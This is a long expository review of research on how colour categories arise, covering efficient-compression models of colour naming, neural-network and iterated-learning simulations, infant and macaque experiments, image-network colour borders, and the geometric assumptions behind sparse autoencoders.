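Baronchelli and colleagues tested one such bias in 2010 by removing it. In their simulations, agents negotiated colour categories along the range of visible hues. The populations reproduced the statistical pattern of the World Color Survey when the agents' ability to distinguish neighbouring hues varied along the range as it does in people, but not when the agents distinguished all hues equally well. The rules of negotiation were the same both times, so the shared pattern came from the agents' vision.

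### Complexity, accuracy and usefulness

Colour vocabularies also differ in size, and bigger ones are more precise but take more effort to learn and use. Yendrikhovskij's *On colour categorization of nature* proposed a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) later formalized the idea with the information bottleneck, a general method for compressing one variable while keeping information about another.

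In their model, a speaker sees a chip and has a slightly uncertain idea of its colour, M, which they represent as a bell-shaped spread around the chip in CIELAB. The speaker chooses a word, W, and the listener uses it to infer the colour, U. An optimal language makes the following quantity as small as possible:

F = I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

I(M; W), the complexity of the language, is the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker has in mind. If all 330 chips are equally likely, the complexity is 0 bits for a language with one word, 1 bit for a language with two words that each cover half the chips, and 8.4 bits for a language with a separate word for every chip. I(W; U), the accuracy, is the number of bits the word carries about the colour. The number β sets how much accuracy counts compared with complexity.

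A word cannot carry more information about the colour than about the speaker's idea of it, so accuracy never exceeds complexity. If β is 1 or less, a language can do no better than to have one word for everything. As β rises, adding words becomes worthwhile, one after another. Suppose that splitting a category would add 0.50 bits of complexity and 0.48 bits of accuracy. Multiplied by β, the gain in accuracy is 0.494 at β = 1.03, which is too small to offset the added complexity, and 0.504 at β = 1.05, which is enough.

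Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the languages of the World Color Survey lie close to the theoretical limit, at values of β averaging about 1.03. The theory also predicts gradual boundaries between categories, and regions where no single name dominates, because a new category starts weak and strengthens as β rises. Agarabi and Dyimini, two languages in the survey, each have six main categories, but Agarabi speakers agree less about blue. The theory puts both languages just after the point where blue appears, with Agarabi closer to it.

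The rotation test again favoured the real systems, which had a better trade-off than all 39 of their rotated versions in 93% of the languages. If position on the hue circle made no difference, we would expect this in only one language in 40, or 2.5%.

However, the calculation also needs an assumption about how often people want to talk about each colour, and the researchers estimated this from the naming data themselves. They tested each language with an estimate based on other languages, so that the model could not be fitted to the language under test. But if languages share a pattern for some reason other than efficiency, the estimate will contain that pattern, and real systems will score better than rotated ones because of it. When the researchers assumed that people need to talk about all colours equally often, the mismatch between predicted and actual naming rose from 0.18 to 0.39, on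 a scale where 0 is a perfect match. That was still better than the 0.65 of a model based on an earlier efficiency criterion.

The model also wrongly predicts that yellow emerges at the earliest stage, before black, white and red, because yellow stands out among the chips in CIELAB. The survey languages with the fewest categories have words for black, white and red, but no dominant yellow category. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be slightly less efficient than they could be. Red might instead appear early because of something that neither the shape of the colour space nor the estimated need captures.

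Gibson and colleagues put usefulness first. They measured how well a language identifies a chip c by its average surprisal,

S(c) = Σ P(w|c) log₂(1/P(c|w))

where the sum is over the words w that people use for the chip. If everybody uses the same word for exactly 10 equally likely chips, each of those chips has a surprisal of log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A word for 20 chips gives 4.3 bits. With 80 chips, the average was 3.80 bits for English, 3.86 for Bolivian Spanish and 4.88 for Tsimane'. An English colour word thus leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among 14 chips, and a Tsimane' word about as much as a choice among 29.

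In all three languages, and throughout the World Color Survey, reds and yellows had lower surprisal than blues and greens. To explain this, Gibson and colleagues examined 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main object. Objects were more often red, orange or yellow, and backgrounds more often blue or green. Chips in colours common in objects had lower surprisal, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.57 in the three languages. On this account, languages name warm colours more precisely because people talk about objects more than backgrounds.

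Usefulness could also explain why the Tsimane' use colour words less consistently. When Gibson and colleagues showed people two objects that differed only in colour, one after the other, the Tsimane' mentioned colour much less often than English speakers did. But they mentioned it more for manufactured objects, such as cups and combs, than for fruit and vegetables. Colour may be more useful for telling manufactured objects apart, because two plastic cups can be identical except for colour, while a ripe banana also differs from an unripe one in other ways.

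The compilers chose photographs that showed noticeable objects, so the collection is not a neutral sample of the environment. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the causation may also run the other way. Some fruits may have evolved warm colours because primates notice them easily. Visual salience would then help to explain both the colours of the objects and the precision of the words.

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues reply in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) that the structure of perceptual space may be enough to explain the advantage of warm colours. They still find signs of communicative need in colour naming beyond what perception predicts, though for different reasons from Gibson and colleagues. Both groups therefore think need plays some part, but they disagree about whether the difference between warm and cool colours is evidence for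 it.

### Networks that develop colour words

It is hard to change one factor at a time when studying how people name colours, because they all have human eyes, a culture and a lifetime of experience. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used a pair of neural networks instead. The speaker network received one of the 330 survey chips and sent one of 1,024 possible words. The listener network received the word and two chips, and had to pick the one the speaker had seen. The networks were trained only on success in this game, so nothing directly rewarded them for using few words or resembling a human language.

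The networks could have used a different word for every chip, but the naming systems from 60 successful runs lay close to the information-bottleneck limit. Their complexity was between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, within the same narrow, low range as human languages. Harder games, in which the two chips could be closer in colour, produced somewhat more complex systems.

The networks used simple naming systems even though this made them somewhat less accurate. Chaabouni and colleagues also built naming systems by clustering the colour chips directly. In a game of medium difficulty, the simplest clustered system that never failed had a complexity of 3.75 bits, while the most successful networks reached 98.8% accuracy with 2.68 bits. More precise words would have improved the networks' accuracy, so the ease of the task doesn't fully explain the simplicity of their systems.

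Chaabouni and colleagues traced the simplicity of the networks' colour-naming systems to the communication channel by varying how discrete the messages were. In the most discrete version, the speaker always sent exactly one word. In the others, it could send a blend of words during training, and a temperature setting controlled how far the blend could depart from a single word. As the channel became more continuous, the naming systems became more complex, and at the highest temperature they were also clearly less efficient. A possible explanation is that a blend can carry small differences between neighbouring colours that a single word cannot. By contrast, enlarging the speaker network while keeping the channel discrete made the systems even simpler.

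Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming does not depend on specifically human biology and may be a general property of discrete communication. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (2020) supports part of this conclusion, reporting that networks reached a human-like trade-off even though the listener had to reconstruct the colour from the word alone. The conclusion holds for the trade-off but not for the location of the categories. Chaabouni and colleagues gave their networks colours as CIELAB coordinates and used CIELAB distances to determine which pairs of chips the networks had to distinguish. Because CIELAB is modelled on human vision, human biology was part of both the input and the task. Replacing CIELAB with a space based on another animal's vision would test whether the networks still put their boundaries where people do.

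### Iterated learning

Languages also have to pass from one generation to the next. In iterated learning, each learner sees examples produced by the previous learner, infers a system from them, and produces examples for the next. The method is useful here because, under certain conditions, the final systems depend only on the learners' biases, not on the starting system.

Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved this in 2007 for learners who follow Bayes' rule. Every learner has the same prior, P(h), which gives the probability of each possible naming system h before the learner has seen any examples. After seeing examples d, the learner calculates the posterior

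P(h|d) = P(d|h)P(h) / P(d)

and adopts a system at random, with these probabilities. Suppose that the learners of one generation already hold systems in the proportions given by the prior. The examples that they produce then have the overall probabilities P(d), and a system h′ occurs in the next generation with probability

Σ P(h′|d)P(d) = P(h′)

where the sum is over all possible sets of examples. The proportions have not changed, so the prior is a stable state of the chain. If every system can eventually give rise to every other, the chain approaches this state from any starting point.

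Suppose there are only two systems. One separates green from blue, with a prior of 0.7, and the other merges them, with a prior of 0.3. Each learner sees one example, which points to the teacher's actual system 90% of the time. If the example points to separation, the learner adopts the separating system with probability 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95. If it points to merging, that probability is 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. In a chain that starts with the merging system, the probability that a learner separates green from blue is 0.28 after one generation, 0.45 after two, 0.65 after five and 0.70 after ten. In a chain that starts with the separating system, the probability falls towards 0.70.

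A well-taught learner mostly reproduces the teacher's system, so one generation reveals little about the learner's prior. Over many generations in a chain of this kind, small departures from the teaching accumulate in the direction the prior favours, making its influence easier to see.

The result depends on learners choosing at random from their posterior. Suppose they always adopt the most probable system instead. With a prior of 0.7 for separating green from blue, each learner would follow whatever its single observation suggests, and the chain would end up with each system half of the time. With a prior of 0.95, learners would always separate the two colours, whatever they saw. A real chain can still reveal the direction of a bias, but we can't infer the exact prior from it without knowing how the learners choose.

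Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Griffiths ran a large experiment of this type with people in 2013. Participants saw some colours labelled using an artificial system of colour terms, then classified other colours. Their answers became the examples for the next participants. Over successive generations, the systems came to resemble those of the world's languages. Participants did not have to communicate with each other or use the colours for anything, so their biases as learners were enough to produce this convergence.

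But a prior is whatever the learner brings to the task, and adults already know a language with colour words and have spent years looking at coloured objects. A chain of adults removes the influence of the artificial starting system but not of these earlier experiences. The experiment therefore supports an explanation in terms of learners, but it does not show whether their bias comes from vision, the environment or the colour words they already know.

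Researchers also disagree about whether learning alone is enough. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) describes an argument that learners favour only simplicity, and that the pressure to be informative must come from people using the language. A preference for simplicity alone would eventually favour a single word for all colours. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier, 2023) combined the two pressures in neural networks, which learned from the previous generation and then communicated with each other. These networks converged to efficient systems similar to human ones. Neither iterated learning nor communication alone produced this outcome as clearly. This result does not contradict the experiment with people, because people may start with a richer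 bias than an untrained network.

In 2025 Nathaniel Imel and Noga Zaslavsky ran a version of the experiment with large language models. The models learned artificial colour-naming systems from examples in the prompt, and each generation's answers became the next generation's examples. These systems started out random, and they too became more efficient and more similar to those of human languages. Imel and Zaslavsky take this as evidence of a human-like bias, because the models had not been trained for efficiency in the information-bottleneck sense.

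But a language model's prior comes largely from text, which is full of colour words. The model can learn from it that "navy" is a kind of blue and that ripe tomatoes are red, and many web pages pair colour names with numerical coordinates. Invented labels prevent the model from repeating English words, but it can still group colours as English does and attach the new labels to those groups. The chain can't show whether the model would have the same bias if it hadn't learned from people who already name colours this way. Infants and monkeys are a better test of this because they have no colour words.

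## Colour categories without colour words: infants, monkeys and image networks

An image network, like an infant or a monkey, can learn to recognise objects without being given the name of any colour. If such learners still divide the hues as adults do, words cannot be the only source of human colour categories. These learners cannot name a colour chip for an experimenter, so researchers have to infer their categories from other evidence, such as how long an infant looks at a colour or which colours a monkey confuses.

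### What infants treat as new

Infants tend to look longer at new things. In a novelty-preference experiment, an infant looks at one colour until it is familiar and then sees that colour next to a second one. If the infant can tell the two apart but does not look longer at the second, researchers infer that the infant treats them as the same kind of colour. According to Live Science's *Babies Can Sort Colors Before They Learn the Words for Them*, earlier studies had tested infants on some colours, but none had systematically covered the whole spectrum.

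Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, did this with hues from the World Color Survey's chip array, so they could compare the infants' boundaries with those of 110 languages. According to Medical Xpress' *Study with infants suggests color categorization is biological* (2017), the infants divided 14 colour samples into at least five categories: red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

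Some of these boundaries may come from an early stage of vision. The eye has three kinds of colour receptor, the L, M and S cones, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Cells further along the visual pathway compare L with M, and S with the other two. Together, these comparisons divide the hue circle into four parts. de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, note that this division can account for four of the five distinctions the infants made. Maule and Franklin (2019), in *Color categorization in infants*, suggest that languages later form their categories around such boundaries. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* provides related evidence for the split between warm and cool colours, reporting that responses in V1, the first visual area of the cortex,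 cluster by whether a colour excites the L cones or the M cones more.

Other boundaries may have a different origin. The infants had no pink category, and *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* found that adults were no more sensitive to colour differences at the purple-pink boundary than elsewhere. The paper suggests that the two findings may be connected.

These results don't establish that the infants were born with their colour categories. In *The origin of color categories*, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) object that the infants in all such experiments were at least several months old and had already had a lot of exposure to their culture. They had spent those months among clothes and toys whose colours adults had chosen. The infants also came from a single culture, according to Science News' *Babies categorize colors the same way adults do*, although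 the researchers expect the same result elsewhere. Testing infants who grow up among differently coloured objects would help to show whether the categories are inborn or learned from their surroundings.

Looking times also depend on how different the colours appear to the infant. Skelton and colleagues found that distance in CIELAB did not predict the infants' novelty preference. But colours that are equally far apart in CIELAB may not look equally different, so two colours that are far apart in CIELAB could still look alike to an infant who has no categories.

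### Four macaques and 64 hues

Macaques have almost the same cones as people and a similar visual cortex, so they should share human colour categories if those categories come directly from vision. Davidoff and Fagot reviewed the animal evidence in 2010 and found it inconsistent. A 1979 experiment had found human-like categories in macaques, but it had inadvertently made colours from different categories easier to tell apart than colours from the same one. A later experiment found a boundary between green and blue in people but not in baboons, but it tested only greens and blues, so it could have missed categories among other colours.

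Garside and colleagues tested macaques on 64 hues, equally spaced around a full circle in the CIELUV colour space and all with the same lightness and saturation. On each trial, a monkey saw a coloured disc for 750 milliseconds, then a grey screen for 600 to 900 milliseconds, and then four discs, one of which was exactly the same colour as the first. The monkey chose a disc by looking at it. Four monkeys completed 209,456 trials.

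The monkeys got a drink only for choosing the exact match. People who do this kind of task usually pick a point on a continuous ring of colours and need no reward. With monkeys, rewarding near misses could have reinforced the biases that the experimenters wanted to measure.

A monkey's mistakes in remembering colours can provide evidence of colour categories. If it has a category centred on a particular green, its memory of nearby colours should drift towards that green. Mistakes should therefore lean in opposite directions on either side of the green, and the hue where the direction changes is the centre of the category. Experiments with English speakers had found four such centres: pink, orange, green and blue. Red and yellow may be missing because a set of colours with equal lightness and saturation contains no good example of either.

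The standard analysis fits a bell curve to the matches for each colour and measures how far the peak is from the correct answer. For the monkeys, it gave two category centres, a peach at 17 degrees on the hue circle and a teal at 212 degrees. All four monkeys showed evidence of this pattern. According to this analysis, macaques share two colour categories, which differ from those of people.

### How an uneven colour space imitates a category

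The CIELUV colour space is designed so that equal distances look like equal differences in colour, but it achieves this only approximately. If neighbouring teals look more alike than other neighbouring colours do, a colour at the edge of the teal region has more lookalikes on the teal side. A monkey's mistakes will then lean towards teal even if its memory has no bias in that direction.

Consider three hues, P, Q and R, in that order and one step apart in CIELUV. In the first case, the steps look equal, but there is a category centre somewhere beyond R. In the second case, there is no category, but Q and R look more alike than P and Q do. With some invented percentages, the mistakes could be as follows:

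| Mistake | Category beyond R | Uneven space |
|---|---|---|
| Q mistaken for R | 20% | 20% |
| Q mistaken for P | 10% | 10% |
| R mistaken for Q | 10% | 20% |
| P mistaken for Q | 20% | 10% |

In both cases, the average match for Q is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 steps towards R, so we can't use the average to distinguish them. We can instead compare how often Q is mistaken for R with how often R is mistaken for Q. A category makes the first mistake more common than the second. In an uneven space, both are equally common, because Q is exactly as similar to R as R is to Q.

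Garside and colleagues looked for this difference in a similarity matrix, a table of the 64 cues against the 64 possible choices. Similarity is highest along the diagonal, where the choice equals the cue. A category shifts this band of high similarity to one side without changing its width. An uneven space keeps the matrix symmetric about the diagonal but widens the band wherever the hues look unusually alike. When the researchers simulated both situations, the standard analysis produced the same two apparent categories in each, although only one simulation contained categories.

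They then fitted three models to the monkeys' choices. The null model has just two parameters, one for how quickly similarity falls with distance and one for noise. The category model adds a shift for each of the 64 colours. The uneven-space model instead adds the 64 distances between neighbouring colours. To compare the models, the researchers used two standard scores, for which lower is better:

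AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed choices, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of trials. With thousands of trials, BIC penalises each extra parameter more heavily than AIC does. The researchers also applied the models to data from an earlier experiment with people:

| Data and score | Null | Category | Uneven space |
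|---|---|---|---|
| Four monkeys, AIC | 199,397 | 198,005 | 196,792 |
| Four monkeys, BIC | 199,416 | 198,616 | 197,402 |
| People, AIC | 76,563 | 74,864 | 75,585 |
| People, BIC | 76,577 | 76,191 | 76,912 |

For the monkeys, the uneven-space model has a better BIC than the category model by 1,214 points. The two models have the same number of parameters, so the difference comes entirely from fit. The uneven-space model also fit better in all 100 repetitions of the comparison on resampled trials. Garside and colleagues conclude that macaques have no shared colour categories, and that the peach and teal centres come from unevenness in CIELUV.

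For people, the category model scores better by 721 points. Garside and colleagues think that human matches reflect both categories and an uneven space, partly because matches are widely spread around blue and pink. The scores support the uneven space less clearly, since that model scores better than the null model on AIC but worse on BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily. The uneven-space model has a separate distance for every pair of neighbours, so a simpler version with one or two bunched regions might do better. Nobody has yet fitted a model that combines both mechanisms, which Garside and colleagues say is needed to settle the question.

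The people and monkeys also did different tasks, which weakens the comparison between species. The people matched colours on a continuous ring without feedback, whereas the monkeys chose from four discs and learned after each trial whether they were right. When 72 people did the four-disc task online, also without feedback, the standard analysis again found four centres, but each person did too few trials to be analysed individually with the models. The researchers argue that feedback is unlikely to explain the difference between species, since the monkeys' biases persisted despite it. This is reasonable, but giving people the four-disc task with feedback would be a better test.

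In these models, a category is a pull towards a centre. On another view, common in research on perception, categories stretch the colour space at their boundaries or compress it inside them. Categories of that kind would make the space uneven but leave confusions symmetric, so the uneven-space model would fit better even if the monkeys had them. Garside and colleagues acknowledge that an unevenness could reflect a cognitive mechanism. Their analysis is therefore better evidence that the monkeys lack a shared pull towards particular colours than that they lack categories of any kind.

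### A private category and nine years of training

One of the four monkeys, CA, had a third bias, centred on pea green. For this bias the similarity matrix was asymmetric, as expected for a real category. Garside and colleagues infer that a monkey can form a colour category without language, and that their method would have detected shared categories if there had been any.

The second inference is less secure. When the researchers fitted the models to CA's choices alone, the uneven-space model still fit better than the category model, with a BIC of 95,853 against 96,962. The evidence for the green category therefore comes from one region of the matrix, not the overall comparison. The category could still be real, because a comparison over the whole circle can easily miss a pull that affects only a few hues. But such a comparison could also have missed a weak pull shared by all four monkeys.

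Garside and colleagues suggest that language makes people's colour categories agree. This is plausible, but people and monkeys also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not vary language. De Vries and colleagues cite a patient, known as RDS, who had difficulty naming colours but could still sort them into categories. Categories can therefore survive impaired naming, but RDS may well have formed his with the help of words before the impairment, so his case is weak evidence about where they came from.

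Two weeks after the macaque study, the journal published an editorial piece on the same subject, *Human and primate categorical understanding of color*, by Lindsey and Brown (2025). Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026), including Bevil Conway from the earlier study, reported new evidence in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement with a set*. Their two macaques had spent nine years learning the colours of twelve shapes. The colours were six hues, each at two levels of lightness. In a matching task unrelated to the shapes, the standard analysis found four to six biases in each monkey, compared with two in the earlier animals.

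The species stayed the same while its experience changed, so the result supports the idea that colours become categories when they matter for behaviour. However, the two monkeys' biases were not in exactly the same places, and Feibes and colleagues' model comparison was inconclusive about whether the biases reflected categories or an uneven colour space. The trained monkeys did make a different pattern of mistakes, but we don't yet know whether they had acquired categories in the sense of the earlier study.

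### Seven borders in an image network

An experimenter can control everything an artificial network learns from. De Vries and colleagues examined ResNet-18, an image network trained to sort photographs from ImageNet into 1,000 kinds of object. The photographs were labelled with the names of objects but not colours.

The researchers kept the network's weights fixed and replaced its output layer with a new classifier. They trained the classifier on pictures of the word "color" in hues from a few narrow bands of the hue circle, with one class for each band. Then they tested it on hues from the whole circle to find where it switched from one class to the next.

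Suppose two neighbouring bands are centred on 30 and 70 on a hue circle of 360 units. If the network represents hue evenly, the classifier should switch from one band to the other at about 50, and if both bands move up by 10, the switch should move to 60. If there is a category border at 50, the switch should stay there when the bands move. De Vries and colleagues trained 900 classifiers, using 150 positions for each number of bands from four to nine. The switches clustered at about seven hues. Researchers had earlier used the same reasoning to study colour categories in pigeons.

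These borders were not completely fixed. The researchers measured how far the pattern of classes had to shift to match the pattern for another set of bands. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74% with the distribution for a network trained directly on the seven categories, and by 48% with the distribution for a simulation in which the borders moved freely. It differed significantly from both. The network's representation is therefore closer to categorical than to continuous, but not fully categorical.

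A second method started with 100 random sets of seven borders and briefly trained a classifier on each set. If a network already treats two colours alike, a classifier should quickly learn to group them. The sets that the classifiers learned best were used to produce new sets, over 40 generations. The final borders matched those from the first method, except the one between green and turquoise, which had also been less sharp in the first method's results.

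For comparison, ten people, including two of the paper's authors, matched colours to one of seven discs on a tablet. The borders between their colour categories also stayed largely in place when the discs changed. As in the network, categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in the greens. The researchers showed statistically that the people agreed with each other, but they judged the match between people and the network mainly by eye. Human borders may also be a less stable standard than these results suggest. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* cites recent findings that categorical effects vary with attention, the task and the observer's experience.

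### Why a stable border can come from an uneven space

The macaque experiment raises the question of whether an uneven space could also produce the network's borders, and a simple calculation shows how it can. Suppose that the classifier assigns each hue to the band with the nearest activations, and that the activations change by one unit for each step in hue, except for an extra jump of size J at hue 50.

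If the bands are centred on 30 + s and 70 + s, their positions in activation space are 30 + s and 70 + s + J. The point halfway between them is

50 + s + J/2

The jump runs from 50 to 50 + J, so this point is inside the jump when s is between −J/2 and J/2. The classifier then switches at hue 50. With J = 10, the border stays still while the bands move by up to 5 in either direction. With J = 40, it stays still as long as the bands remain on opposite sides of hue 50. With no jump, the border moves whenever the bands move.

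A stable border therefore shows that the network's activations change faster at some hues than at others. If categories are the regions between these points of faster change, the network has categories. But the test does not detect a pull towards a centre, which the macaque study tested for. The two studies use "category" differently, so finding stable borders in the network does not contradict finding no shared categories in the monkeys.

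The jump could also come from the experimenters' choice of coordinates. De Vries and colleagues took their hues from HSV, a colour space that rearranges a screen's red, green and blue values. At full saturation, the HSV hue circle follows the edges of a cube, so it turns a corner at each of six colours, and its brightness changes between them. To check whether this produced the borders, the researchers varied the brightness of the background and added grey words as distractors. These changes moved some borders, but only slightly. The researchers also replaced the path along the edges with a true circle inside the cube. The borders became noisier, but when the brightness varied as well, they were again close to the original ones. The corners of HSV are therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

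Unsupervised methods in general face this problem. As with the stretched rectangle, regions where the measure of distance is wrong can look like groups in the data. Trying a second measure helps, but the two may share errors, as CIELUV and CIELAB may. A more informative test is to look for a property that no change of distances could produce, such as the asymmetric mistakes in the macaque experiment.

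### What the photographs, the architecture and the task contribute

The photographs could explain the borders if their colours already form clusters. De Vries and colleagues collected the hues of very bright, saturated pixels from 535,497 ImageNet pictures and, following Yendrikhovskij's work on photographs, used k-means to divide them into seven clusters. Many of the cluster borders were close to the network's, but they did not line up exactly.

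To test whether the photographs were sufficient, the researchers trained the same architecture on the same pictures to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. This network had some stable borders, but they did not divide the hue circle as people do. Since both networks were given the same images, the image statistics alone cannot explain the difference. However, the scene task has only two answers and the object task has 1,000, so the cause could be the number of distinctions a network has to make rather than anything special about objects.

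Reviewers asked whether an untrained network would also have colour categories, citing reports of face-selective and number-selective units in such networks. De Vries and colleagues then tested a ResNet-18 with random weights. Its borders were much noisier than the trained network's, but in their published reply they acknowledge a general tendency towards stable borders and say that forming categories may be inherent to the network's structure. They do not report how strong this tendency is, so we cannot subtract it from the trained network's result.

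They also trained a network on pictures whose hues they had shifted at random, so that a banana could be any colour. Its representation no longer followed the hue circle and had no clear borders. Human-like borders therefore seem to require both consistent colours in the pictures and a suitable task. The architecture matters less, since three deeper versions of ResNet had similar borders, as did most of five other image networks, but VGG-19 did not.

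de Vries and colleagues conclude that colour categories can develop as a side effect of learning to recognise objects. They suggest that models based on communication may succeed because they take into account how useful each colour is, not because communication itself is essential. The network had no colour labels, but people had chosen the 1,000 object classes and labelled the pictures. If two classes differ mainly in colour, as lemons and limes do, the labels reward a network for separating yellow from green. The experiment removes colour words, but not the influence of human vocabulary.

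### Later comparisons between networks

In *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (2025), Akbarinia, who also co-wrote the ResNet study, compared 28 trained networks with human colour names. Akbarinia first trained a simple classifier on each network's activations to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In the test, two pictures showed the same Munsell chip and the other two showed typical examples of two colours, such as red and orange. The chip was assigned to the colour whose example the classifier did not pick as the odd one out. The test covered all 28 pairs of eight human categories, and the score was the share of 209 chips for which the result agreed with human data.

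Networks trained only on ImageNet agreed with people on up to 76% of the colour chips. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, reached 89% with its visual part alone and 95% when its language part chose among colour words. Akbarinia attributes most human colour categories to vision and the rest to language. But CLIP and the ImageNet networks also learned from different pictures, so captions may not account for the whole difference.

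An even simpler method, which uses no network, assigns each chip to the nearest typical colour in red, green and blue coordinates. It agreed with people on 68% of the chips, as good a score as one of the two ImageNet networks, which raises doubt about whether the networks add anything. Akbarinia replies that when only high-confidence answers count, the rule's score falls to a third while the networks' scores hardly change. This is evidence that the networks do add something. But the test supplies the typical example of each human category, so a network only has to place the borders between them. It does not show that the network would find those eight categories by itself.

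Comparing only the final categories can also exaggerate disagreement between networks. Suppose a chip scores 51 for red and 49 for orange in one network, and the reverse in another. The networks assign the chip to different categories although their scores are almost identical. Akbarinia found that networks generally agreed more on such scores than on the final category.

The clearest evidence about the task's effect comes from 24 of the 28 networks, which shared an architecture and trained on the same roughly four million pictures, mostly of indoor scenes, but each learned a different task. Their best agreement with human categories ranged from 16% to 82%. Networks that classified objects or scenes did best, which suggests that the earlier scene network failed because its two-way task was too coarse, not because it involved scenes. Networks that reproduced a picture or removed noise from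 it did badly, so learning to reconstruct pictures was not enough to produce human-like colour categories.

Some tasks without object names gave better results. A network trained to find the edges of surfaces in three dimensions had human-like colour categories, while one trained to find edges in the flat picture did not. The correct answers in the three-dimensional task describe geometry, so a network can draw colour borders roughly where people do without learning people's names for objects.

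## What sparse autoencoders and other discovery methods assume

In the colour experiments with image networks, the researchers chose the hues and trained classifiers to find where a network divides them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) receives only the network's activations, with no list of properties to look for, so its design limits which features it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what the most common designs assume about the data.

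### What an encoder can isolate

The encoder is the part of an SAE that turns an activation x into coefficients. It first gives each latent a score, vᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. It then replaces the list of scores v with the nearest list in a set S of permitted lists:

g(v) = the π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

This operation is a projection onto S, and SAE designs differ in the set they use. For ReLU, S contains every list without negative numbers. For TopK, it contains the lists that have no negative numbers and at most k nonzero ones. JumpReLU sets scores below a threshold θ to zero and leaves the others unchanged, which we can write as

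g(v) = ReLU(v − θ) + θH(v − θ)

where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others. (H is itself a projection, onto lists of zeros and ones, after adding ½ to each number.) If the scores are 3, 2, 0.5 and −1, ReLU gives 3, 2, 0.5 and 0. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 gives 3, 2, 0 and 0, and TopK with k = 1 gives 3, 0, 0 and 0.

The projection determines where a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active wherever its score is positive, which is everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU only moves the boundary. With either design, a latent can match a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else, an assumption called linear separability. Suppose the activations for "warm", "hot" and "scalding" lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line. Any latent that is active at 2 is also active at 1 or at 3, so no latent can be active only for "hot", however long the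 SAE trains.

With TopK, whether a latent is active also depends on the scores of the other latents. If we ignore the offsets bᵢ, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so the same latents stay active. TopK therefore assumes that concepts differ in direction rather than in size. It also allows the same number of active latents for every input, which suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. Real concepts may occupy different numbers of dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent truth in one dimension and the days of the week in two.

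*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this analysis to groups of latents. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. For a finite set of examples, a single ReLU latent can isolate a concept only if the hull of the concept's examples does not overlap the hull of all the others. A group of latents that must be active together can isolate the concept if the hull of its examples contains none of the others. "Hot" passes this second test, because one latent can be active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, and only "hot" activates both. "Warm or scalding" fails it because "hot" lies in between, and a larger dictionary would not help. Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

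Hindupur and colleagues tested their predictions on artificial clusters. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision (how much of a latent's activity falls on the concept) with recall (how much of the concept activates the latent). A perfect latent scores 1, and one that activates on the whole concept and twice as many points outside it scores 0.5. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but no more than 0.5 for one it could not. TopK latents scored rather poorly on both clusters.

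They then made five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so a k of about 8 was enough only for the smallest cluster. The ReLU and JumpReLU encoders used more latents for the larger clusters and reached 80% for nearly all of them.

### How an SAE can cut a circle into categories

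All of these clusters had gaps between them, but many properties vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied such properties in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. When they gave the model numerical colour codes, its activations formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl. Moving an activation along the surface smoothly changed the colour names the model predicted, so the model uses this arrangement.

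An SAE can represent a curve or surface of this kind with one small group of latents whose directions span the space that contains it. The same latents are then active at every point, and only their coefficients change. Bhalla and colleagues call this capture. The SAE can also tile the curve, using different latents for different stretches. In an inefficient mixture of the two, which they call dilution, many overlapping latents are active and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

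Suppose, as an illustration, that a network represents hue as a circle of radius 1, with every hue equally common. A TopK SAE with k = 2 and four latents, pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, can rebuild every hue exactly. For example, a hue at 30 degrees has coefficients of 0.87 and 0.5 on the first two latents. Each latent is active on half of the circle, so these latents do not resemble colour categories.

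Now suppose k = 1 and the SAE has six latents. It does best with directions 60 degrees apart, which explain 91% of the variance. Each latent is active on its own sixth of the circle. A researcher who looked at examples might label the latents red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, and conclude that the network has six colour categories. But rotating all six directions by 30 degrees leaves the error unchanged and moves every border to the middle of a former category. With twelve latents, the SAE would explain 98% of the variance and divide the same circle into twelve categories. The circle itself has no borders, so their number and position both come from the SAE.

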